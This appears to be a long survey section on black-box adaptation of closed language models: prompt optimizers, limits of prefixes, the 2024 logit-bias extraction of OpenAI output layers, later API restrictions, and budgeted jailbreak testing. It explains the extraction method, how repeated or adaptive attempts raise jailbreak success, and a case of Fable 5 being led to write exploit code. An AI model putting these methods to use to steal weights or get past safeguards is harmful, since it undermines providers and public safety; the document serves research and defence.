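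GEPA's win over reinforcement learning needs more qualification. GEPA beat GRPO on HotpotQA and IFBench, but GRPO had barely changed Qwen's score on the first and slightly lowered it on the second. On AIME-2025, GRPO raised the score by nearly 11 points and finished six points ahead of GEPA. The abstract's "up to 35x fewer rollouts" counts only the 678 runs before GEPA found its best IFBench prompt. The full search used 3,593, and a customer can't know partway through that no better prompt will follow. Counting full searches, GEPA needed between 3 and 13 times fewer runs than GRPO. Each run is one pass through the whole system and may involve several billed calls.

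### Later tests on closed models

The strongest successor so far is SkillOpt, from May 2026. *Skill Issue* (2026) explains that GEPA freely rewrites a whole instruction, whereas SkillOpt makes small additions, deletions and replacements in a single document and accepts only strict improvements. *SkillOpt* (2026) reports that adding a document optimized this way raised the closed model GPT-5.4's score from 41.4 to 62.5 on spreadsheet tasks and from 77.6 to 91.2 on questions about document images. Trace2Skill, a rival method, reached 53.2 on the spreadsheet tasks.

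SkillOpt did not always outperform GEPA. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) compared the two on a locally run DeepSeek model. GEPA raised accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 from 85.2 to 90.8 percent, while SkillOpt produced no significant gain. The comparison used only one optimization run per method, so another run might give a different prompt and score.

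Singhal and colleagues tried to avoid running a new search for each task. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to read ten graded answers and write a prompt in one attempt. Training used 12,800 trial prompts, each scored on ten questions, for a total of about 128,000 runs of the open model gpt-oss-20b. On gpt-oss-20b, the trained model's prompts beat GEPA's on two of three benchmarks. On a fourth benchmark, which was not used in training, GEPA's prompts scored 65.5 percent and the trained model's scored 54.4 percent.

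The trained writer's prompts did little to improve closed models' scores on a set of puzzles. The average change was +1.2 points for GPT-5 nano, −2.7 for GPT-5.4 nano and −1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The best of ten prompts added 8.5 points on GPT-5 nano, but a customer would need more queries to find out which prompt was best. SkillOpt's larger gains came from searching on the closed model itself.

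Evidence on transfer between models is mixed too. Agrawal and colleagues used prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B on GPT-4.1 Mini, unchanged, and saw an average gain of 9 points. When prompts transfer this well, a customer could run the whole search on their own machine and query the closed model only to check the result. But *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that prompts optimized on DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than hand-written ones on both benchmarks when used with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

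Query budgets have fallen below the 8,000 calls of Black-Box Tuning. In *ROMA* (2026), a variant called GEPA+ reached 32.3 percent on AIME-2025 with GPT-4.1 Mini after 150 scoring calls, while GEPA reached 30.0 percent after 560. Agrawal and colleagues measured 49.3 percent for the same model before any optimization, so the test conditions must have differed, and scores from different papers are not comparable. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), GEPA brought Muse Spark 1.1 to a perfect validation score after 263 to 485 calls, far fewer than the 6,000 allowed for GPT-5.6 Sol.

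A prompt can also fit its training examples too closely. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt for a computer-using agent grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195 as it added lessons about particular training tasks. The first optimized prompt made the agent worse on new tasks. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on this risk, under which the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the prompt's length. For a 300-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound requires about 2.8 million examples to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, that accuracy on new cases is within 10 points of the measured value. That guarantee covers every possible prompt of that length, so it requires far more examples than a search that tries a few dozen prompts would need. In practice, customers have to rely on a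 separate test set.

### Why a prefix mainly draws out existing skills

Some of the gains come from telling the model what form of answer the grader accepts, which doesn't change its mathematical ability. GEPA's MATH-500 prompt instructed the DeepSeek model to give only the boxed answer and to use exact values instead of decimals, which turned near misses into matches. A prompt can also lower scores without changing that ability. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective, the optimizer found an instruction padded with irrelevant facts that cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025 from 76 to 10 percent, mostly because the model ended its answers with an unfilled placeholder.

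*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) gives a mathematical reason to expect prompting to have limits. It studies prefixes, which are vectors placed before the content at every layer, like the layered prompts of *BBTv2*. Any text prompt or soft prompt is equivalent to some prefix, so a limit on prefixes also applies to text prompts and soft prompts.

The argument concerns attention, the step in which each token takes a weighted average of information from other tokens. Suppose the raw weights on three content tokens are 6, 3 and 1. The model divides by their sum, which gives shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A prefix adds its own raw weight, say 10, and the sum becomes 20. The content tokens now receive 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the prefix receives 0.5. The first token still gets twice as much as the second. In general:

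share with prefix = original share × (1 − share taken by the prefix)

A one-vector prefix makes the layer's output a mixture of its old output and a vector that doesn't depend on the content. Fine-tuning can change the raw weights themselves, for example from 6, 3 and 1 to 1, 3 and 6.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on very small models. They trained one to sort digits in ascending order with 91 percent accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85 percent accuracy, but a prefix achieved 0 percent because the model kept attending to the smallest digits first. A second model had learned four tasks and picked among them at random. A single prefix vector could select any of the four with at least 90 percent accuracy. With a prefix, a larger model performed a new task that combined two old ones, sorting and then adding one, with 93 percent accuracy.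 It scored 1 percent on a task that required counting repeated digits, which its training had not covered.

The size of the prefix does not explain the last failure. In a smaller model with the same training, a weight adjustment with the same number of trainable parameters as the prefix reached 92 percent on the counting task.

The equation is exact only where the prefix has not yet altered the content's representations. For a text prompt, this is the first layer. Later layers receive altered inputs, so their attention can change. Petrov and colleagues show for two simplified layers that each added term depends on a single content token, while fine-tuning can change how pairs of tokens interact. They leave open how far these limits apply to large models. A prompt can select and combine so many of a commercial model's skills that a customer with an everyday task may never reach the limits.

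*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes the argument's practical importance. In its experiments, prefixes changed attention patterns considerably but still performed badly, so a fixed attention pattern may not explain the weak results. The finding is consistent with the equation, because a prefix lowers every content token's share of attention and changes what later layers receive.

Other work also supports the view that prompts draw out existing skills. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) searched, without using correct answers, for short cues to place at the start of an answer. These cues made models without instruction training reason better than GEPA's openings did. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a prompt as evidence about which of its training tasks the model faces, and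 conclude that some targets cannot be reached without changing the weights. In *HALLMARK* (2026), GEPA made Claude Haiku 4.5 better at spotting fabricated citations, but the larger Claude Opus 4.7 caught far more with an untuned prompt at a similar rate of false alarms.

### Models that a prefix can steer anywhere

A later theorem seems to contradict this. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved that there are fixed weights with which a single attention head can approximate any continuous function on a sphere, given the right prefix. With more layers, the result extends to functions that map one sequence to another.

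In this construction, each prefix vector stores one sample input and the desired function's value at that input. Attention averages the stored values, giving more weight to samples that are more similar to the new input. Suppose one sample has similarity 1 and value 0, and another has similarity 0.6 and value 10. With a sharpness setting of 10, the weights have a ratio of e¹⁰ to e⁶, or about 55 to 1, and the output is about 0.18. More samples and sharper weighting bring the output closer to the desired function.

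The two results are compatible because this construction needs no new attention pattern among the content tokens. Each input attends only to the prefix, which already contains the answers. The first theorem also applies to a model with any weights, while the second concerns weights designed for the purpose. Petrov and colleagues consider the full construction highly unlikely to arise from training on real data.

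It would also need enormous prefixes. The bound on prefix length is proportional to ε raised to the power −(10 + 14m + 4m²), where ε is the error and m is the dimension of the sphere. At m = 8, the smallest value the proof allows, halving the error multiplies the bound by 2³⁷⁸, a 114-digit number. The true requirement may be much smaller, since nobody has shown that the bound is tight.

Other universality results have similar conditions. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one finite transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt, but that transformer is also purpose-built. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, avoided special weights by using a random, untrained attention layer. But they calculate the soft prompt from the layer's weights, and a customer of a closed model can't see the weights or send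 a soft prompt.

Yu and colleagues proved that, for certain sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can be prompted with text to give every possible set of answers at a given level of accuracy if the prompt's length can grow only polynomially with the length of the answers. They also showed that finding the best text prompt is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. GEPA and its successors can find good prompts but cannot prove that no better one exists.

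### What the customer's prompt leaves untouched

An optimized prompt affects only the requests that contain it, not other customers' sessions. Petrov and colleagues note that a server can process requests with different prefixes in one batch, which it could not do if each customer had changed the weights.

The provider's filters also stay in force, because they check requests or answers outside the model. Refusals trained into the model are more vulnerable, since a prompt acts on the same computation that produces them, and some people search for prompts that get past them. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* reports running into a provider's filter by accident. The provider refused requests asking Claude Fable 5 to analyse failures and rewrite prompts for teams of AI agents, and labelled those requests as cyber-related. GEPA produced no prompts for that model.

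## The 2024 logit-bias extraction and what providers return now

Prompt optimizers only need to send prompts and read the replies. Until early 2024, customers of OpenAI and Google could also set a logit bias and read the log-probabilities of a few tokens, which together revealed part of the models' weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this combination to recover the whole output layer of two OpenAI models for under 20 dollars. Both companies have since restricted it.

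The method treats each query as a measurement and combines the measurements with linear algebra, unlike the searches described so far, which look for a better input.

### How logits reveal the last layer

Before a language model scores the next token, it condenses the text so far into a hidden vector h. The output layer is a matrix W with one row per token, and it produces the logits by multiplication:

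logits = Wh

The hidden vector is much shorter than the vocabulary. The first Llama models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but hidden vectors of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers, so the 32,000 logits could not all vary independently.

A toy model with four tokens and a hidden size of two shows the effect. Suppose the rows of W are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog", (1, 1) for "ball" and (2, −1) for "car". Three prompts then give these logits:

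| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | "cat" | "dog" | "ball" | "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |

An outsider who sees only the logits can work out that the third set equals the second minus the first. Any further prompt will also give a linear combination of the first two sets. The number of independent sets is the rank of the collected data, which here is two, the same as the hidden size. The outsider also learns two equations that hold for every prompt: the logit for "ball" equals the logit for "cat" plus the logit for "dog", and the logit for "car" equals twice the logit for "cat" minus the logit for "dog".

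To estimate a real model's hidden size, an outsider collects logits for more prompts than the hidden size and counts how many of the sets of logits are independent. Rounding errors make this count unreliable, so Carlini and colleagues used singular values, which measure how much the data vary in each independent direction, and looked for a sharp drop. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 values. The estimate was within one of the true size for five of six open models. For GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

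The same data almost give W. In the toy model, the first two prompts assign each token a pair of logits: (1, 3) for "cat", (2, 1) for "dog", (3, 4) for "ball" and (0, 5) for "car". These pairs are the rows of WG, where G is the two-by-two matrix whose columns are the secret hidden vectors. The outsider knows WG but cannot separate W from G, because a model with output layer WG and hidden vectors G⁻¹h would produce the same logits. For instance, doubling every number in W and halving every number in h leaves the logits unchanged. Carlini and colleagues proved that this ambiguity makes exact recovery of W impossible for a transformer whose layers add their outputs to their inputs. On the six open models, after they accounted for G, the typical error per weight was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a random matrix.

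### Two features in combination

No commercial API returned the full set of logits. OpenAI returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. Each log-probability is the token's logit minus a constant that all tokens share, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. But the vocabulary had about 100,000 tokens, and customers could not choose which five they saw.

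A logit bias let customers raise a chosen token's score, but if an API returns only text, they learn only whether the model now outputs that token. When the API also returned a list of the top tokens' log-probabilities, customers could use the bias to push any token into the list, read its log-probability and subtract the known bias.

When an API offered both logit bias and log probabilities, Carlini and colleagues' best method recovered four logits per query, to 23 bits of precision. With logit bias alone, their best method searched for biases that made tokens tie. It needed 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many, and reached 18 bits of precision.

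### What the extraction cost

OpenAI gave the researchers permission to test five models that were available on January 1, 2024.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
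| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finding a model's hidden size costs less than extracting its final layer, because scores for a few thousand tokens are enough to count the dimensions, while extracting the layer requires scores for the whole vocabulary. OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct but asked the researchers not to publish the sizes of the two GPT-3.5 models. The researchers extracted the layers of Ada and Babbage only, and later deleted the data. Their widely quoted estimate of under 2,000 dollars to extract the layer of GPT-3.5-turbo applies to the instruct version, and the chat version would have cost four times as much.

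The query budgets were up to 20 million for Ada's layer and an estimated 400 million for GPT-3.5's, far more than the 8,000 calls of Black-Box Tuning. Each query was a few tokens long, which kept the price low. Time would have been a tighter limit, since 400 million queries at an illustrative 100 per second would take about 46 days.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this one layer, although the hidden size gives some indication of a model's total size, which providers keep secret. They also saw no obvious way to extend the method to the layers beneath, because it depends on the output layer being a plain matrix multiplication, and those layers are not.

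### Disclosure and the changes of early 2024

According to a web post with the same title as the paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers had the idea in 2020 but realized only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. They built a working attack in November and notified the vulnerable providers in December. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Anthropic did not need to change its API because it had never offered logit bias.

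Both companies limited requests that used logit bias and log-probabilities together. OpenAI did this by returning log-probabilities computed without the customer's bias, so a bias no longer brought new tokens into the list. Outsiders could still run the slower search that uses logit bias alone.

The researchers had considered stronger defences. Removing logit bias altogether would have hurt customers who used it to control what a model writes. Adding random noise to the scores would have made them less useful. Limiting the number of biased queries per prompt would have required the provider to pool records of all users' queries, because an attacker can open many accounts. They also proposed adding fake dimensions to the output layer so that the model looks wider than it is, and showed how GPT-2 Small could pass for a model with a hidden size of 1,024.

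### The leak as a means of accountability

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same leak and argued in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) that providers might want to keep it. The subspace that contains a model's logits can serve as its signature, so customers could check which model they are using and when it changes, which they normally have to take the provider's word for.

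In the toy model, the signature consists of the two rules. If a later answer has logits of 2, 1, 3 and 3, it satisfies both, so it fits the same output layer. Logits of 2, 1, 3 and 4 break the second rule, so the output layer must be different. Finlayson and colleagues tested the idea on saved training stages of Pythia 70M. An output from one stage fitted that stage's subspace but not those of the stages before and after it.

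The signature also helps outsiders tell what kind of change a provider has made. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but still fit the old signature, the provider has probably altered a hidden instruction or fine-tuned only the layers below the output. If the signature changes, the provider has fine-tuned the output layer too. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a company could use the signature to check whether a rival is serving a model stolen from it, or that an auditor could catch a provider selling an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. They concede that a dishonest provider could avoid detection by fine-tuning the model slightly.

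Finlayson and colleagues also estimated the hidden size of GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI had asked Carlini's team to withhold. In nearly 6,000 sets of scores, the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They chose 4,096 as the hidden size because designers usually pick powers of two or sums of them, and about 500 corrupted answers would explain the excess. However, 4,608 is also a sum of powers of two and is closer to the data. From 4,096 they inferred a total of about 7 billion parameters, which would put roughly 6 percent of the weights in the output layer. The parameter count is even less certain than the hidden size, since a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, can have far more parameters at the same hidden size.

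The accountability argument depends on price. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that a full signature of a model like GPT-3.5-turbo costs $512 with both features and $16,384 with logit bias alone. OpenAI's API also gave varying answers to identical queries, and a method that allows for this costs an estimated $2,724. A regulator could pay any of these sums, but few customers would do so each time they suspected the model had changed.

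The case for restricting the features depends on how much harm the leak could do. Finlayson and colleagues argue that knowing a model's hidden size doesn't help a competitor much without the training data and human feedback. They think the most dangerous consequence is that methods for copying a model from its full outputs become about 25 times cheaper. Carlini and colleagues worried more that knowing the output layer could strengthen other attacks. Nobody had demonstrated such an attack when the providers acted, and the restrictions also took away a check that customers could have run themselves.

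### Number formats from 20 log-probabilities

Even without logit bias, a few log-probabilities still reveal something about how a provider runs its model. Zhang, Rando and colleagues inferred the number format of a model's logits from a single API call (*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026).

Computers store numbers in formats of limited precision, and less precise formats can represent fewer values. Suppose a format holds only multiples of 0.25 and a model with three tokens has logits of 2.25, 1.5 and 0.75. The log-probabilities are −0.528, −1.278 and −2.028, which are not multiples of 0.25, but adding 2.778 to each makes them so. If the logits had been 2.3, 1.5 and 0.7, no single shift would have worked for all three. The researchers search for such a shift for each candidate format. Real formats space their values unevenly,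 and with 20 log-probabilities a match by chance is unlikely.

Zhang and colleagues could reliably distinguish four number formats: one 32-bit, two 16-bit and one 8-bit. They found 32-bit logits in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, and logits in the 16-bit format BF16 in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The finding applies only to the logits, and a provider may store the weights in another format. The search runs on the outsider's own computer, so a provider that returns 20 log-probabilities cannot prevent it by limiting the number of queries.

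### Measuring calibration with one query per question

Logit bias also has legitimate auditing uses, such as checking whether a model is calibrated. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that statements it rates at 80 percent are true 80 percent of the time. Checking this normally requires access to the probabilities. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) showed how to check it from text answers and a logit bias, with one query per question.

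They ask the model a yes-or-no question and have it always pick the higher-scoring answer. Without a bias, it answers "yes" when its probability for "yes" is at least 0.5. A bias moves that threshold to any chosen value t:

bias on "yes" = −ln(t / (1 − t))

For a threshold of 0.8, the bias is −1.39. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 has a logit for "yes" that is 2.20 above the logit for "no". After the bias, "yes" still leads by 0.81, so the model answers "yes". With a probability of 0.7, the lead before the bias is only 0.85, so the model answers "no". The auditor learns whether the probability is above 0.8 but not its exact value.

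To measure calibration, the auditor splits the questions into random groups and gives each group a different threshold. Suppose 40 percent of one group pass a threshold of 0.8 and 30 percent of another pass 0.9. Then about 10 percent of all questions have probabilities between 0.8 and 0.9. If 32 percent of the first group pass and are true, and 26 percent of the second, then about 6 percent of all questions are true and fall in that range. The model rated the questions in that range at around 85 percent, but only 60 percent of them are true, so it is overconfident there. If it were calibrated, about 8.5 percent of all questions would be true and fall in that range instead of 6 percent, a difference of 2.5 percentage points. Adding up such differences over all ranges gives the calibration error.

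Plaud and colleagues tested the method on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which stood in for a closed API. With one query per question, it was considerably more accurate than asking the model to state its confidence. Carlini and colleagues' method of recovering the hidden scores needed four to five queries per question to reach similar accuracy. Plaud and colleagues also used 1,024 questions to find a temperature that corrects overconfidence. With one query per question, they achieved over 98 percent of the improvement possible with full access to the probabilities.

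The method requires less access to the model, but its estimates improve more slowly as questions are added. According to the researchers' error bounds, cutting the squared error of the calibration estimate to a tenth takes about 316 times as many questions, compared with about 32 times as many when the probabilities are visible. The method also works only for questions with two possible answers and requires an API that accepts a logit bias.

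### What the leading models return in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic now expose much less on their leading models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, returns no log-probabilities and accepts no custom values for temperature or top_p, a setting that restricts the choice to the most likely tokens. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, has adaptive reasoning always on, which means the model decides when and how much to reason. The documentation for LiteLLM, a tool that passes requests on to many providers, lists the previous version, Fable 5.1, as rejecting non-default temperature and top_p.

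| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | Not on GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | None announced between September 22 and November 9, 2026 |
| Logit bias | Still documented in August 2026, but absent from the GPT-6 guide | Not offered in March 2024, and none announced in autumn 2026 |
| Temperature and top_p | Fixed on GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Fixed on Fable 5.1; Haiku 5.5 can reject custom values (October 2026) |
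| Visible reasoning | Summaries (GPT-5.2, December 2025) | Summaries on request (Haiku 5.5, October 2026) |
| Fine-tuning | Existing active customers only, with no new jobs after January 6, 2027 | None announced between September 22 and November 9, 2026 |

It is harder to establish what Google returns now. Gemini 2.0 returned enough log-probabilities for Zhang and colleagues to infer its number format, but newer models may have different settings.

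OpenAI restricts its smaller models less. Its *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top_p and log-probabilities from their requests only when the model reasons before answering. Customers can switch reasoning off on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. An outsider can still get log-probabilities cheaply, since Luna costs 10 cents per million input tokens, but can't get them from the strongest model.

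OpenAI withdrew log-probabilities gradually. In a developer forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user reported that GPT-5.1 still returned them, while other models in the GPT-5 series gave an error stating that reasoning models do not support them. OpenAI ties the restriction to reasoning and does not describe it in its documentation as a defence against extraction. The 2024 change to logit bias was a response to work by Carlini and colleagues, but there is no comparable evidence that the later removals were a response to extraction research.

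Reasoning also makes log-probabilities less informative. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. The probability of the final token depends on that chain, so it may change between runs if the chain does.

Both companies offer summaries of the reasoning, and Anthropic encrypts the full text, partly to hinder distillation. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also rejects requests that supply the beginning of the model's answer or force the model to call a particular tool. Customers had used both techniques to control the form of an answer.

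### What honest users lost

Without log-probabilities, people who adapt models by gradient-free search lose their most precise signal. They have to ask the same question repeatedly and count the correct answers. Telling a 60 percent success rate from a 65 percent one with reasonable confidence takes about 750 answers per prompt, while log-probabilities can show the difference with one call per prompt. Needing so many more calls makes written feedback of the kind GEPA uses more valuable.

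Auditors cannot use the calibration method of Plaud and colleagues on any model that does not accept logit bias, and they also lose a simple way to detect that a provider has changed a model. On GPT-6 Astra, they also could not apply the corrected temperature that the method finds. Researchers face a similar problem when they study response bias, a model's habit of favouring answers such as "yes" or "A" whatever the question. *RBCorr* (2026) suggests estimating this bias in closed models by sampling many answers at a high temperature, but warns that the result may be less precise. Where the provider fixes the temperature, researchers can only repeat the question at the default setting.

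Developers lost some control over output, because logit bias had let them forbid certain words or imitate fine-tuning by shifting a model's style. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* depends entirely on the feature. Its fixed list of biases can match the ideal correction exactly only if each token needs the same relative adjustment everywhere in the text. GPT-6 still supports structured outputs, which make an answer follow a set format, so customers who used logit bias only to set the format have a substitute.

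Fixed sampling settings also make results harder to repeat. Many developers set the temperature to zero so that a model chooses its most likely token each time and gives nearly the same answer to the same prompt. After Claude Opus 4.7 stopped accepting the setting in April 2026, a developer asked in *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* how others were coping without it. Random variation between runs also makes prompt optimization harder, because a new prompt may score higher by chance. Fixed settings may help providers watermark text, however. Anthropic notes that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might not carry the company's watermark if the customer has changed the sampling settings.

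On May 7, 2026, OpenAI announced the timetable for ending fine-tuning, which will affect customers who need more than a prompt can do. In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one customer wrote that they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give fictional characters a consistent personality because a prompt with retrieved documents had not been enough. According to the notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. After January 6, 2027, their owners will not be able to train replacements.

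## Safeguards tested under a limited number of queries

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer a request its safeguards should block. Looking for one by trial and error is a gradient-free search in which each attempt is scored by how much of the prohibited answer the model gives. Published tests usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a method obtained an answer. This rate means little without the query budget, the number of tries allowed per request, because the same method will usually succeed more often with 500 tries than with 5.

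### Success rates under a shared budget

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, August 2026) compared 11 existing methods by giving each the same number of calls to the target model. It counted calls for three reasons. Every method has to query the target, but only some also use a second language model or gradients. Quotas, rate limits and abuse detection limit how many calls an attacker can make. And an outsider can count calls exactly but can only guess at the computation inside a closed model.

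The test used 200 harmful requests on GPT-4o and four models with public weights. Each method had up to 100 calls per request and could adapt to earlier answers. Another model judged every answer, and the attempt ended at the first success. He and colleagues recorded the success rate at each limit from 1 to 100 calls and counted calls to any helper model separately.

Which method looked stronger depended on the number of calls allowed and the target model. On Llama 3.1 8B, one method led another by 60.5 to 43.5 percent after 5 calls but trailed it by 91.5 to 96.0 percent after 100. On GPT-4o, the first method led by 85.0 to 54.5 percent after 100 calls.

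Counting only calls to the target model can make a method look more efficient than it is if it also relies on calls to another model. The method with the highest average success rate, 98.7 percent, needed only 3.9 target calls per request but made many calls to its helper model. A method that He and colleagues then built used few calls of either kind and succeeded on 85 percent of requests to GPT-5 within 20 target calls.

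### The arithmetic of repetition

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n tries fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one success is about 1 percent after 10 tries, 10 percent after 100 and 63 percent after 1,000. With a safeguard ten times as strong (p = 0.01 percent), the chance reaches 63 percent after 10,000 tries. The attacker needs ten times as many tries, but the stronger safeguard doesn't stop an attacker who can afford them.

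The formula also shows the limits of a test in which every attack fails. If 1,000 independent tries all fail, p could still be 0.3 percent, since a safeguard that weak would withstand 1,000 tries about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, an attacker with 10,000 tries would almost certainly get through.

The judge's errors accumulate in the same way. If its errors were independent, a judge that wrongly counts 1 percent of harmless answers as successes would record a false success on 63 percent of requests after 100 tries at each.

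Real attempts are not independent, partly because some requests are harder than others. In the Llama test, the 60.5 percent success rate after 5 calls would imply about 17 percent per call if every call had the same chance. The formula then predicts 98 percent after 20 calls and practically 100 percent after 100. But 17 of the 200 requests were still unanswered after 100 calls, because the easy ones had been answered early and the rest were more resistant.

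Attackers can also learn from failed attempts. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covered 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts. Most of the remaining successes came from searches that adapted to the model's answers, while fixed disguises almost never worked. Cisco tested 15 closed models and found that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 2.74 percent of single-message attempts and 24.68 percent of longer conversations. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 2.19 and 11.16 percent. But three Amazon models did better in the longer conversations, so persistence doesn't help against every model.

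### Tests that defenders run

Defenders worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all harmful requests in a field. Once someone finds one, the next request may take a single try, no matter how many tries it took to find the jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's main defence against jailbreaks. Separate models, called classifiers, check what the user sends and what the model writes, and can stop an answer partway through. The paper reports that in an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. We can't tell from that average how much repeating a prompt would help. If every prompt had an independent 4.4 percent chance of working on each try, 16 tries would give about an even chance of at least one success. If the same 440 prompts always worked and the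 rest never did, repeating a failed prompt would be useless, but anyone who had one of the 440 would succeed every time.

Anthropic therefore also pays people to search for ways around its safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a test of a later version of the system, and SecurityWeek reports on the bounty programme for Claude Fable 5.

| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
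| Bounty on a prototype (published January 2025) | 183 active participants, about 4,720 hours | Nobody got answers to all ten questions |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats | Four got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, January 2026 | Over 1,700 hours | No attack got answers to all eight questions |
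| Bounty on Fable 5, June 2026 | Over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |

The hours participants spent on the prototype were estimated from usage logs, with a 90 percent interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to 15,000 dollars. No participant got answers to more than six of the ten questions, counting only answers about as detailed as an unprotected model's. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

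The version in the public challenge was more usable, and no one passed every level in the first five days. Four people did so on the sixth or seventh day. Participants averaged about 80 chats an hour. At that pace, the 1,000 hours of the Fable 5 bounty would amount to about 80,000 chats, far fewer than it took to produce one universal jailbreak in the public challenge.

Two features of the challenge made the search easier than it would be in practice. An automatic grader checked whether each answer was detailed enough, which gave participants a reliable score to optimize. A real attacker would have to carry out the instructions to learn whether they were right. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but on a live service it could retrain them after studying the attempts.

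Government testers can have an even better signal. Anthropic gave US and UK government testers the classifiers' scores, which ordinary customers never see. A search that fails with those scores is stronger evidence that a safeguard works than an equally long search that fails without them.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, measures attack effort in expert time. Its testers needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse against one leading system, using a publicly known weakness. They needed more than 7 hours against another system, released six months later, and had to develop a new jailbreak. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

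The roughly 40-fold rise comes from comparing two systems in one of the best-defended fields, so it is weak evidence about safeguards in general. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of the institute, Davies (2025) put the time at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute found almost no correlation between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack. It attributes differences in resistance mainly to how much work companies put into their defences.

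### Results from the summer of 2026

According to Quartz, Anthropic said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations had spent thousands of hours before release testing Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert hours and bounty hours aren't directly comparable, but the contrast with 7 hours about a year earlier suggests a real improvement.

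Narrower failures followed within days. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government responded on June 12 with export controls, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. It restored Mythos 5 to some US organizations after the government approved their access on June 26, and restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak was minor because every other model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

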